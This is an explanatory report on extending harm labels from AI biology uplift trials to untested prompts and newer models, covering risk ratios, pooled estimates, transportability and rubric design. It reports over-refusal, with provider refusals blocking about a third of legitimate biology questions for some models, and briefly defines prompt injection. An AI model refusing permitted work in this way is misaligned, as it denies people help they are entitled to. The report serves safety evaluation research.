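# Extending harm labels from AI uplift trials to untested prompts and newer models

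## What an uplift trial measures and what a harm label says

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. In AI safety, the word usually refers to tasks relevant to misuse, especially in biology, where the worry is that a model could help someone with little training do work that normally takes years of laboratory experience. An uplift trial measures this difference. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

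AI developers also need to teach a model in public use which requests to answer, which to answer in part and which to decline. They do this with harm labels, which are judgements about whether the model should give the help involved in a particular prompt or response. These labels could sensibly be based on evidence from uplift trials, since a response that leaves nobody better able to do harm is difficult to object to on misuse grounds. But a trial result describes a group of people over days or weeks of work, not a single prompt or response.

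### Uplift and the risk ratio

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that recites alarming facts may therefore give no uplift if a search engine turns up the same facts as quickly, so the comparison group has to have those tools. The control condition specifies what that group may use, which in most trials is the internet without AI.

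Where each participant either succeeds or fails, the usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

An uplift trial could use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as baking a sourdough loaf that rises properly. Suppose 100 beginners take part, 50 with a model and 50 with only the internet. If 30 people with the model succeed (60%) and 20 without it do (40%), the risk ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean people with the model did worse.

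The ratio does not reflect absolute size, so 3% against 2% is also 1.5. It also has no finite value when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues, who apply the same ratio to scores as well as success rates, treat that case as a warning sign, because the model has made possible something that people could not do before. They also recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed along its output.

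### The largest laboratory trial

Most public uplift studies have asked people to write plans or answer questions, and many have been small. Several in Vaccaro and colleagues' table had 25 or fewer people in each group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, with 153 participants working in a physical laboratory.

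The participants were novices, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use as a tool, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers call the middle three the core sequence, and they preregistered completing all three as the main outcome.

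In the control condition, 76 people had ordinary internet access. They could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post to them, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial model, meaning the version or versions that participants used, was therefore a set of models. The set changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. All of the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers place around a model to block hazardous exchanges. This is useful for setting labels, because with the filters on, the trial would have measured the models and the developers' existing labels together.

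Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range runs from models cutting the success rate to a quarter up to models more than doubling it. Only nine people succeeded in all, and one or two more in either group would have moved the figure a long way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates task by task:

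| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (liquid handling) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences reached statistical significance. Cell culture came closest, with a risk ratio of 1.25 (P = 0.059), and the people with models who succeeded at it did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them.

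The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while outside experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be far harder than anyone expected. At the success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The headline result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but only weak evidence against a modest one. The step-by-step figures suggest there may be a modest effect.

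### Labels on prompts and labels on responses

Harm labels apply to either prompts or responses. A prompt label is a judgement about whether a model should answer a prompt, whatever text it would produce. A response label is a judgement about whether a particular response to a particular prompt is too harmful to provide.

Suppose sourdough were something to keep out of beginners' hands. The prompt "Why does my dough collapse in the oven?" has one prompt label. One model might reply that baking takes practice. Another might ask how long the dough had stood, work out that it had stood too long and give a corrected schedule. The two replies deserve different response labels, which can't be determined from the prompt alone.

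In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared harm labels on prompts with harm labels on responses. They gave about 6,000 prompts from public datasets to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had another AI model judge whether each response went along with a malicious intent. Across 41,944 prompt-response pairs, the prompt's original label matched the response label 50.46% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance, was 0.06. Most of the disagreement came from prompts labeled malicious that received harmless responses, since about 53% of the prompts had a malicious label but only 3.66% of the responses were judged harmful.

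That figure probably exaggerates the gap for misuse. In one of the source datasets the malicious label means a harmful request, but in two others it means a prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions and need not ask for anything dangerous. The response labels, which don't have this problem, show that whether a prompt draws a harmful response depends heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven.

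Even a label on the response doesn't measure uplift. Mishra and colleagues asked whether the response complied with a bad intent, but a model can comply and still get everything wrong. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes an evaluation set with separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, but none of these shows whether anyone could do more after reading the text than before.

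### Where developers use each kind

Prompt labels fit the older way of training models to be safe, in which the model learns either to comply in full or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from it. OpenAI's o3, which was trained the older way, fully answered a technical question whose answer could have dangerous uses, then refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. It had learned to react to the prompt's apparent intent, which a change of phrasing could alter.

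OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, trains the model to answer in part. The model can give a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that points to something safer. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

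*r* = *h* × *s*

A plainly unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless response gets little. This scheme requires judging every response the model tries, and a label on the prompt cannot provide those judgements.

The safety score for wrongdoing is based on "meaningful facilitation", which means whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for instance by giving procedural guidance or help with troubleshooting. This standard is very close in spirit to uplift, but Yuan and colleagues describe a written policy that models apply to text. The policy defines what counts as lowering a barrier, and whether such text lowers it for real people is a separate empirical question.

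Filters use both kinds of label. An input filter reads the prompt and blocks it before the model writes anything, while an output filter waits for some or all of the response. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on their data. For four of them, more than half of the exchanges flagged from the prompt alone were safe. Adding the response improved the results, and about the first 30% of it gave most of the improvement, so a filter can stop a bad answer partway through.

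Blocking too much results in over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are safe to answer. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) ran a set of legitimate biology questions through several commercial models. Provider-side refusals blocked about a third of the questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. This suggests that developers set quite different thresholds for refusal. Public datasets differ too. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, sorts biological content by topic into three sets, from a very narrow group with catastrophic potential to a broad range of ordinary biology. Mahato found that such datasets encode different judgements, so he kept their labels separate. The "uplift" in his title means a change in benchmark results, and he cautions that refusal measurements cannot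 establish anything about what people are able to do.

### A handful of effects and many thousands of labels

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the team. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It produced one main comparison, a success rate for each group on each of five tasks, and the more detailed record of steps.

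The 77 people in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day each and attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to roughly 65,000 prompts. The trial recorded whether each person succeeded or failed at each of five tasks, giving 385 outcomes for the group, but it recorded no outcome for any individual prompt.

Safety research needs far more labels than uplift trials can supply. BeaverTails, a public dataset that *When Refusal Looks Safe* draws on, has safety labels for more than 330,000 question-answer pairs. To test their new training method, Yuan and colleagues had each model answer about 9,000 prompts four times, which produced about 36,000 responses to judge per model. METR proposes running perhaps two large trials a year. At that pace, trials could establish a few labels directly, and the others would have to be inferred from those.

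A limited search found no developer's procedure for turning trial outcomes into labels on individual prompts or responses. The search did not cover developers' system cards or their papers on classifiers, so one may exist. Developers have described using trial results at a coarser level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study at Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Non-experts drew up plans with or without a model, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which group they came from. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. According to the paper, the findings informed decisions about mitigation and deployment. Those decisions apply to a model as a whole and do not settle which of its answers to withhold.

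### Four inferences from trial to label

Anyone who wants to get from a trial to a label has to make four inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

A trial measures the combined effect of everything a model wrote for a person and how well that person used it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), yet heavier users were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture. If the amount of help doesn't predict success, it will be hard to tell which answer made the difference. If the group shows no uplift, that doesn't prove every response was harmless, because good advice on one step can be offset by a confident error on another. The transcripts contain both. Participants got workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced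 wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A positive result also doesn't prove that every response was harmful. In the bread trial, one piece of advice about temperature might account for all ten extra loaves, with the rest of the conversation adding nothing.

Most prompts that need a label concern something no trial has tested. The trial gives some reason for caution in extending its results to them, because the direction of the effect varied even among five related tasks in one laboratory. The effect was above 1 for cell culture and slightly below 1 for cloning. Gupta and colleagues found the same variation across whole domains. Hong and colleagues give a pooled estimate for a typical task outside the trial of about 1.4, with a wide margin either way, but this is an average over similar tasks and cannot identify the prompts where the effect is large.

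The participants in 2025 had Claude Opus 4, and by mid-2026 Mahato was testing Opus 4.8. A prompt that got an answer too muddled to help anyone from the older model may get a correct and complete one from its successor. Developers' own trials suggest that this matters. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's results on a virus-reconstruction task, where the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, though the trend is hard to judge without sample sizes. They propose predicting uplift for new models from benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. This would give one number for a model and a type of task, but it would not show which labels had become wrong.

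**The trial's control group and today's alternatives.** A risk ratio depends on the comparison group. In the laboratory trial that group had no AI, which is a sensible choice for measuring what AI adds to the internet. A developer deciding on a label needs a different comparison, because a user refused by one model may open another. In the bread trial, the model raised beginners' success rate from 40% to 60%, a ratio of 1.5. If a freely downloadable model would have raised it to 55%, the ratio against that alternative is about 1.1, and refusing prevents far less than the trial result would suggest.

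## Stating which tasks and users a trial result covers

Before extending a trial result to new prompts, a developer needs a precise statement of what the result covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a fill-in-the-blank sentence for stating a finding. The developer fills in the participants, the task, the AI access they had, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the length of the study. The sentence ends with a statement that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond what the study supports.

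For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the sentence would read roughly like this: among 153 adults from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 changed the share who completed the core sequence by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks. Some of the details matter too:

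| | What the trial covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Novices with four hours of training in using AI models | Trained biologists, and novices with much more practice at using models |
| Tasks | Five separate tasks, with equipment and materials on site | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one project |
| Models | General-purpose models without safety classifiers | Later models, biology-specific tools, software that automates laboratory work |
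| Control condition | Internet without AI, and no messaging or email | Advice from an expert, or help from another AI model |
| Outcome | Reaching a measured standard within eight weeks | Success after a longer period |

The right-hand column mostly lists possible effect modifiers, which are features of the task, user or setting that could change the size of the uplift. The trial held most of them fixed, so it cannot show how much they matter. For labels, the largest gap in coverage is in the tasks.

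### Predicting uplift on an untested task

Hong and colleagues also estimated the uplift on an untested task of the same kind. Because the planned comparisons had so little statistical power, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. It used a hierarchical statistical model, with one layer for the individual tasks and another for the family they belong to.

The first layer works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. A statistical model of this type has the form:

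log-odds that person *i* succeeds at task *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × *m*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

Here *a*ⱼ is how easy the task is, *u*ᵢ is the person's skill, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for someone with AI models and 0 for someone without. The quantity of interest is *b*ⱼ, the effect of having AI models on task *j*. The calculation has four parts, although software does the first three together:

1. The 153 people and five tasks give 765 results, each a success or a failure. These provide an estimate of the effect on each task.
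2. The researchers assume that the five effects come from a single bell curve, and estimate its middle and its width from the same results.
3. Each task's estimate then moves toward the middle of the curve. This is partial pooling, a compromise between treating the tasks as unrelated and treating them as identical. Estimates with little data behind them move furthest. RNA quantification had a risk ratio of 1.58 with an interval from 0.57 to 4.43, so its own results count for less than those for cell culture, where the ratio was 1.25 and the interval ran from 0.97 to 1.62.
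4. For an untested task, the software draws a new effect at random from the bell curve, simulates people attempting the task with and without AI models, and works out the risk ratio. Thousands of repetitions give a range of ratios.

The resulting estimate of the ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions hold, the ratio has an 85.5% probability of being above 1.

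The direction of the estimated effect for the core sequence depends on whether the data are pooled. The raw risk ratio was 0.79, but the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The raw figure depends on the nine people who completed all three tasks, while the pooled one also uses data from everyone who completed one or two. Pooling is a sensible way to handle so little data.

The trial offers little evidence that the tasks form one family. Hong and colleagues compared four statistical models by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Including individual skill improved the score by more than 50 points, while linking the tasks improved it by less than two. Five tasks are also very few for estimating the width of a bell curve, so the researchers' starting assumptions influence the estimate more than usual.

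Predicting the result for an untested task also requires assuming that the task resembles a random draw from the same family. This is rarely true for developers, who look for labels on particular prompts because someone suspects those prompts are dangerous. That suspicion is a reason to think the prompts differ from the average. Developers also usually know something about the task. If it depends on designing a DNA sequence, for example, the cloning result is a better guide than the average of all five tasks, because the models often got sequences wrong.

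The five tasks were not independent, since people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. In virus production, 14 of 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 9 of 76 without, a risk ratio of 1.54. Among only those who had passed cell culture, 14 of 53 people with models succeeded, compared with 9 of 42 without, a ratio of 1.23. This comparison is not between randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that part of the apparent uplift on virus production was uplift on cell culture.

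### How one estimate can support different labels

A label requires a threshold, an amount of uplift that a developer considers too much. Readers can use the published interval to estimate roughly how likely the ratio is to exceed any threshold if they assume that the ratio follows a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common assumption for ratios.

The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.39. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.264 divided by 3.92, or 0.32. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which is 0.23 standard deviations above the midpoint, and about 41% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

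| Risk ratio | Chance that an untested task of this kind exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2.0 | 13% |
| 3.0 | 1% |

The figure in the first row is close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report, so the approximation is a good one.

Suppose two developers both withhold help when there is at least a one-in-four chance that uplift exceeds their threshold. A developer with a threshold of 1.5 would withhold help here and one with a threshold of 2 would not, even though they agree about the evidence. A label that records only "harmful" or "safe" doesn't show why they differ, so anyone reusing it needs to know both the threshold and the chance of exceeding it at which the developer would withhold help.

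### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with AI models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked entirely on a computer, answering difficult biology questions and solving coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

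Those accuracy figures fit 4.16 only if it is an odds ratio; the corresponding risk ratio is about 3.5. The distinction matters when comparing this result with the laboratory trial, because odds ratios are further from 1 than risk ratios, especially when success is common. Cell culture had a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. The gap between the studies is still wide, but narrower than comparing 4.16 with 1.25 suggests.

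In the study, ten people from non-science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating in a fixed rather than random order between having models and not having them. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Because the written results come from many questions but only ten people, they are more informative about new questions than about new users. The laboratory trial had 153 people but only five tasks, so its results are less informative about new tasks than about new users.

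People with models did better than people without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of troubleshooting questions, they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for people without models. On one coding task, the scores were 0.778 and 0.167. Novices with models also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

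A plausible explanation for the contrast is that models help more with written questions than with laboratory work, which also requires carrying out the advice by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

But the studies differ in other ways too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts, and their control group started from a very low success rate. A simple division between computer work and bench work also doesn't fit all of the results. Cloning required participants to choose DNA fragments and analyze sequences, which is computer work, yet it was the only laboratory task where the model group did worse.

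The exception among the eight benchmarks, Long-Form Virology, was also entirely computer-based. People with models scored 0.534 on it, and people without them 0.582. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model to find it. The evidence is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, how much a model helps may depend mainly on whether the hard part of a task is finding and applying information that the model gets right.

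To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give similar people a written and a hands-on version of the same task. Putting the tasks from both studies into one hierarchical model would not solve the problem, because the bell curve would probably become too wide to give much guidance about any new task. For now, Zhang and colleagues' result justifies more caution about prompts where a correct answer completes the job, such as a request for an analysis. It is much weaker evidence about prompts where the user still has to do the practical work.

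### Differences between users

A feature can predict success without being an effect modifier, which is a feature that changes the uplift. In the laboratory trial, each additional standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.84 in the group with models and 1.95 in the group without. These increases were about equal, so there was no sign that reasoning ability changed the uplift.

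Hong and colleagues also tested prior biology experience, prior experience with AI models and the number of YouTube searches as possible effect modifiers, and found none. The risk ratio for cell culture was 1.28 among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, close to the 1.25 for all participants.

These tests could easily have missed a difference between groups. They covered only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The best estimate was that each additional standard deviation of prior experience with AI models multiplied the effect, measured in odds, by 0.57. The interval ran from 0.28 to 1.16, so experienced users may have gained far less from the models or slightly more. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as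 many people as testing for the effect itself.

Participants' skill with AI probably affects the result of a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with specialists, many of whom had seen participants use AI less than the researchers expected. Some had seen participants rely on it too much. Most thought that participants in safety tests should have training or already know the tools. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices could have used them more effectively. A label based on the average participant may therefore understate what a practiced user could do with the same model.

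Users' skill with AI models also changes over time. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies in biology, software, education and other fields. The paper lists changing user proficiency among the threats to external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and outcomes. In biology trials, "novice" describes someone's knowledge of biology, so a novice in a later year may know just as little biology but be much better at getting help from a model.

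### Carrying a result to a different population

Once researchers know the effect modifier, adjusting for it can be simple. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when a causal effect from one population can be worked out for another, a property they call transportability. Their basic formula is:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), adding over every value of *z*

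Here *P* refers to the trial and *P*\* to the new population. The outcome is *y*, the modifier is *z*, and do(*x*) means that researchers set the treatment themselves, in this case by giving people a model or withholding it. The formula weights the trial success rate for each kind of user by that kind's share of the new population, then adds up the results.

Suppose some of the beginners in the sourdough trial had baked cakes before and the others had never baked anything:

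| | With a model | Without a model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never baked | 22 of 40 (55%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 1.83 |
| Had baked cakes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1.50 |

Now suppose only a fifth of the people who ask a public model about sourdough have never baked. The expected success rate is 75% with the model (0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 80%) and 70% without it (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80%). The risk ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.07, although the model and its answers are the same. If the developer worries mainly about people who have never baked, the relevant risk ratio is 55% / 30%, or 1.83.

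This works only if people of the same kind respond to the model in the same way in both populations. The trial must also have included every kind of user, and the developer must know how common each kind is in the population the result is being extended to. A developer might estimate this from a survey for public use, but nobody has a reliable count for people planning harm.

Pearl and Bareinboim show their assumptions in a diagram of causes, with an added arrow wherever the trial population and the new population might differ. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that part of the process works the same way in both. An effect is transportable if the trial results and observations of the new population are enough to give a single answer under every causal model that fits the diagram. If there are arrows to every part of the diagram, the trial doesn't help. The data alone cannot show where the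 arrows belong, so whoever draws the diagram has to know why the populations differ.

*z* should also be the actual modifier, not a proxy for it. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers in Los Angeles record people's language skills but not their age, although age is what changes the effect. New Yorkers with the same language skills may be older or younger than people in Los Angeles, so the results for each skill level don't carry over. Self-reported experience with AI could mislead in the same way. A year of practice with 2023 models would look the same on a survey as a year with 2026 models, but the two may teach quite different skills.

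The same formula could in principle apply to tasks, with *z* as a feature such as whether the task requires sequence design. This would avoid assuming that a new task is a random draw. But it requires estimating a separate effect for each kind of task, and the laboratory trial has only five tasks, with one or two of each kind.

### Whether the number or the explanation carries over

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats each study as evidence about "a specific configuration" of people, task, setting and AI system. Under its guidelines, extending a result beyond that configuration requires replication or an explicit analysis of the kind that Pearl and Bareinboim describe. By this standard, a label on an untested prompt is a prediction and should not be presented as a trial result. The guidelines also favor a p-value below 0.005, rather than the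 usual 0.05, for new causal claims about AI.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, doubt that testing for an effect is the right aim. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather researchers recorded in detail how people use the AI, what mistakes they make at each stage and where the AI fails to help. On this view, the finding that carries over to new cases is an explanation of how the AI helps.

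A pilot study had ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and staff helped people who got stuck. Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

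In preparatory work, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. This observation is useful for labeling because it points to a type of prompt, where a good answer depends on the particular machine in front of the user. An average risk ratio can't be used to identify such prompts. The same explanation may have applied to many kinds of equipment, but it did not carry over to another model, since the problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 with its research mode.

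Observation also cannot replace a control group. Four of the five people with o1 completed the procedure, but so did three of the five without it. Someone who watched only the o1 group might have credited the model, without seeing that many in that group may not have needed its help.

The two positions overlap. The guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, because results are hard to generalize without knowing how the effect came about. Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams require the same knowledge. For labels, the most sensible approach is to use the comparison to estimate the size of the uplift, and the detailed observations to decide which untested prompts involve the same kind of help. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which researchers run one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, find the exact points where the AI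 made a difference, and turn those points into test questions for later models.

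## Turning trial results into a rubric

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest finding the points where a model made a difference. Doing this could also produce harm labels. A rubric is a set of written criteria that a person or model uses to score a response. If the criteria describe help that got trial participants past a step where others failed, scorers can look for the same kind of help in answers that no trial has covered.

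The procedure is to divide the task into steps, find the steps where the two groups' results differ, and read the transcripts for help that got people past a step. The next stage is to write criteria for that help, weight them, and test them on transcripts not used to write them. Researchers have used most parts of this procedure separately, but a limited search found no one who had run all of it on an uplift trial.

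### Finding where the groups part

Hong and colleagues divided four of their five laboratory tasks into 22 steps. Cloning had seven, from starting the task and requesting materials to making two DNA products that exactly matched their targets. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last step of cloning. Even so, about the same share of each group finished the core sequence.

The figure of 21 sounds stronger than it is, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who completes the fifth step has completed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead even if the model gives no further help. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to how far each person got in each task:

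log-odds that a person reaches step *k* or beyond = *c*ₖ + *b* × *m*

Here *c*ₖ is how easy it is to get as far as step *k*, *m* again stands for having AI models, and *b* for the effect of having them. The probability that *b* was positive ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task. This is evidence that people with models got further, but because a single *b* covers every step in a task, we can't tell from it which steps the models helped with.

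To find that out, a developer needs the pass rate at each step among people who reached it. The published results allow a rough version for three tasks, because Hong and colleagues set a milestone partway through each:

| Task | Reached the milestone, with models | Reached it, internet only | Went on to finish, with models | Went on to finish, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 of 77 | 49 of 76 | 53 of 58 (91%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
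| Cloning | 22 of 77 | 18 of 76 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| RNA quantification | 14 of 77 | 7 of 76 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

In cell culture, people with models did better than people without them both before and after the milestone. In the other two tasks, more people with models reached the milestone, but a smaller share of those who reached it finished. The models may have been good at getting people started and poor at helping with the precise work needed at the end. They may also have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, and those participants then failed for reasons unrelated to the advice. Even with random assignment, the people who reached the milestone may differ between the two groups, and some of these numbers are very small. The results are useful for deciding which transcripts to read first.

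The choice of steps matters too, because a step that people can skip provides little evidence of why others failed. Virus production also had a milestone, but only 10 people in the model group reached it, while 14 people in that group completed the task.

### Reading the transcripts

Pass rates don't show which advice helped. The laboratory trial had roughly 65,000 prompts, too many for anyone to read closely. METR says that finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages is one of the problems future trials still have to solve.

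Zhang and colleagues offer part of a solution by having participants record their best guess at regular intervals, along with their confidence and notes. When a guess changes from wrong to right, the reader can start with the exchanges just before the change. In a laboratory, the dates when people submitted samples could serve the same purpose. The reader would compare what the model told someone shortly before they passed a step with what it told people who stayed stuck on it.

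Readers who know that a participant succeeded can easily find good advice in the transcript, so they should read it without knowing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they catalogued 28 behaviors in participants' writing, such as deferring to the model. AI models did much of the labeling, without information about whether the writer had been in the group with model access. Readers also need the participant's search history, since the participant may have learned a step from a video even if the transcript seems to explain it.

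Help can speed people up without making them more likely to succeed. In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A criterion such as "helps the user choose materials" would count all of the models' advice on materials as help, while "names materials that would work for this design" would count only the advice that could have led to a correct request.

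### Writing and weighting the criteria

The sourdough trial, in which 20 of 50 beginners succeeded with only the internet and 30 of 50 with a model, can serve as an example. Suppose the researchers had recorded four steps:

| Step | Passed, internet only | Passed, with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Get the starter active | 44 of 50 (88%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Mix a workable dough | 41 of 44 (93%) | 43 of 45 (96%) |
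| End the rise at the right time | 23 of 41 (56%) | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| Bake the loaf through | 20 of 23 (87%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |

The groups start to differ at the rising step. If the transcripts show that people who passed usually had a rising time suited to their kitchen's temperature and a sign to look for in the dough, the criterion should require both, because "discusses fermentation" is too loose.

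There is good evidence for being this specific. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one false, and measured how often the correct answer scored higher. A tie counted as half, so a result of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the most detailed type of rubric, criteria that checked a particular fact were twice as likely as other criteria to separate a pair. Removing those criteria lowered the result on the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

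The weights can come from the failures in the comparison group:

weight of a step = people who failed at that step ÷ people who failed at any step

Of the 30 people who failed with only the internet, 6 failed at the starter, 3 at the dough, 18 at the rise and 3 at the baking, so the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. If the other pass rates stayed the same, perfect help with the rise alone would raise the success rate from 40% to about 71%, while perfect help with baking alone would raise it only to 46%.

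A developer could instead weight each step by the gap between the two groups, but the rubric would then reflect the strengths of the trial model. Most people in both groups of the laboratory trial failed at cloning, and the 2025 models were little help with it. Cloning should still carry a heavy weight, because a later model that got the sequences right would remove a large obstacle.

Regression is another way to get weights. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics, uses a dataset of 1,240 student answers to chemistry exam questions, with 27 criteria but no record of how much each was worth. Regression on the teaching assistants' scores recovered weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. This probably worked so well because the assistants had been adding up fixed points.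 By contrast, a novice's success in a laboratory depends on much more than the text they read, and 12 successes at cloning are far too few to estimate seven weights.

### Scoring three responses

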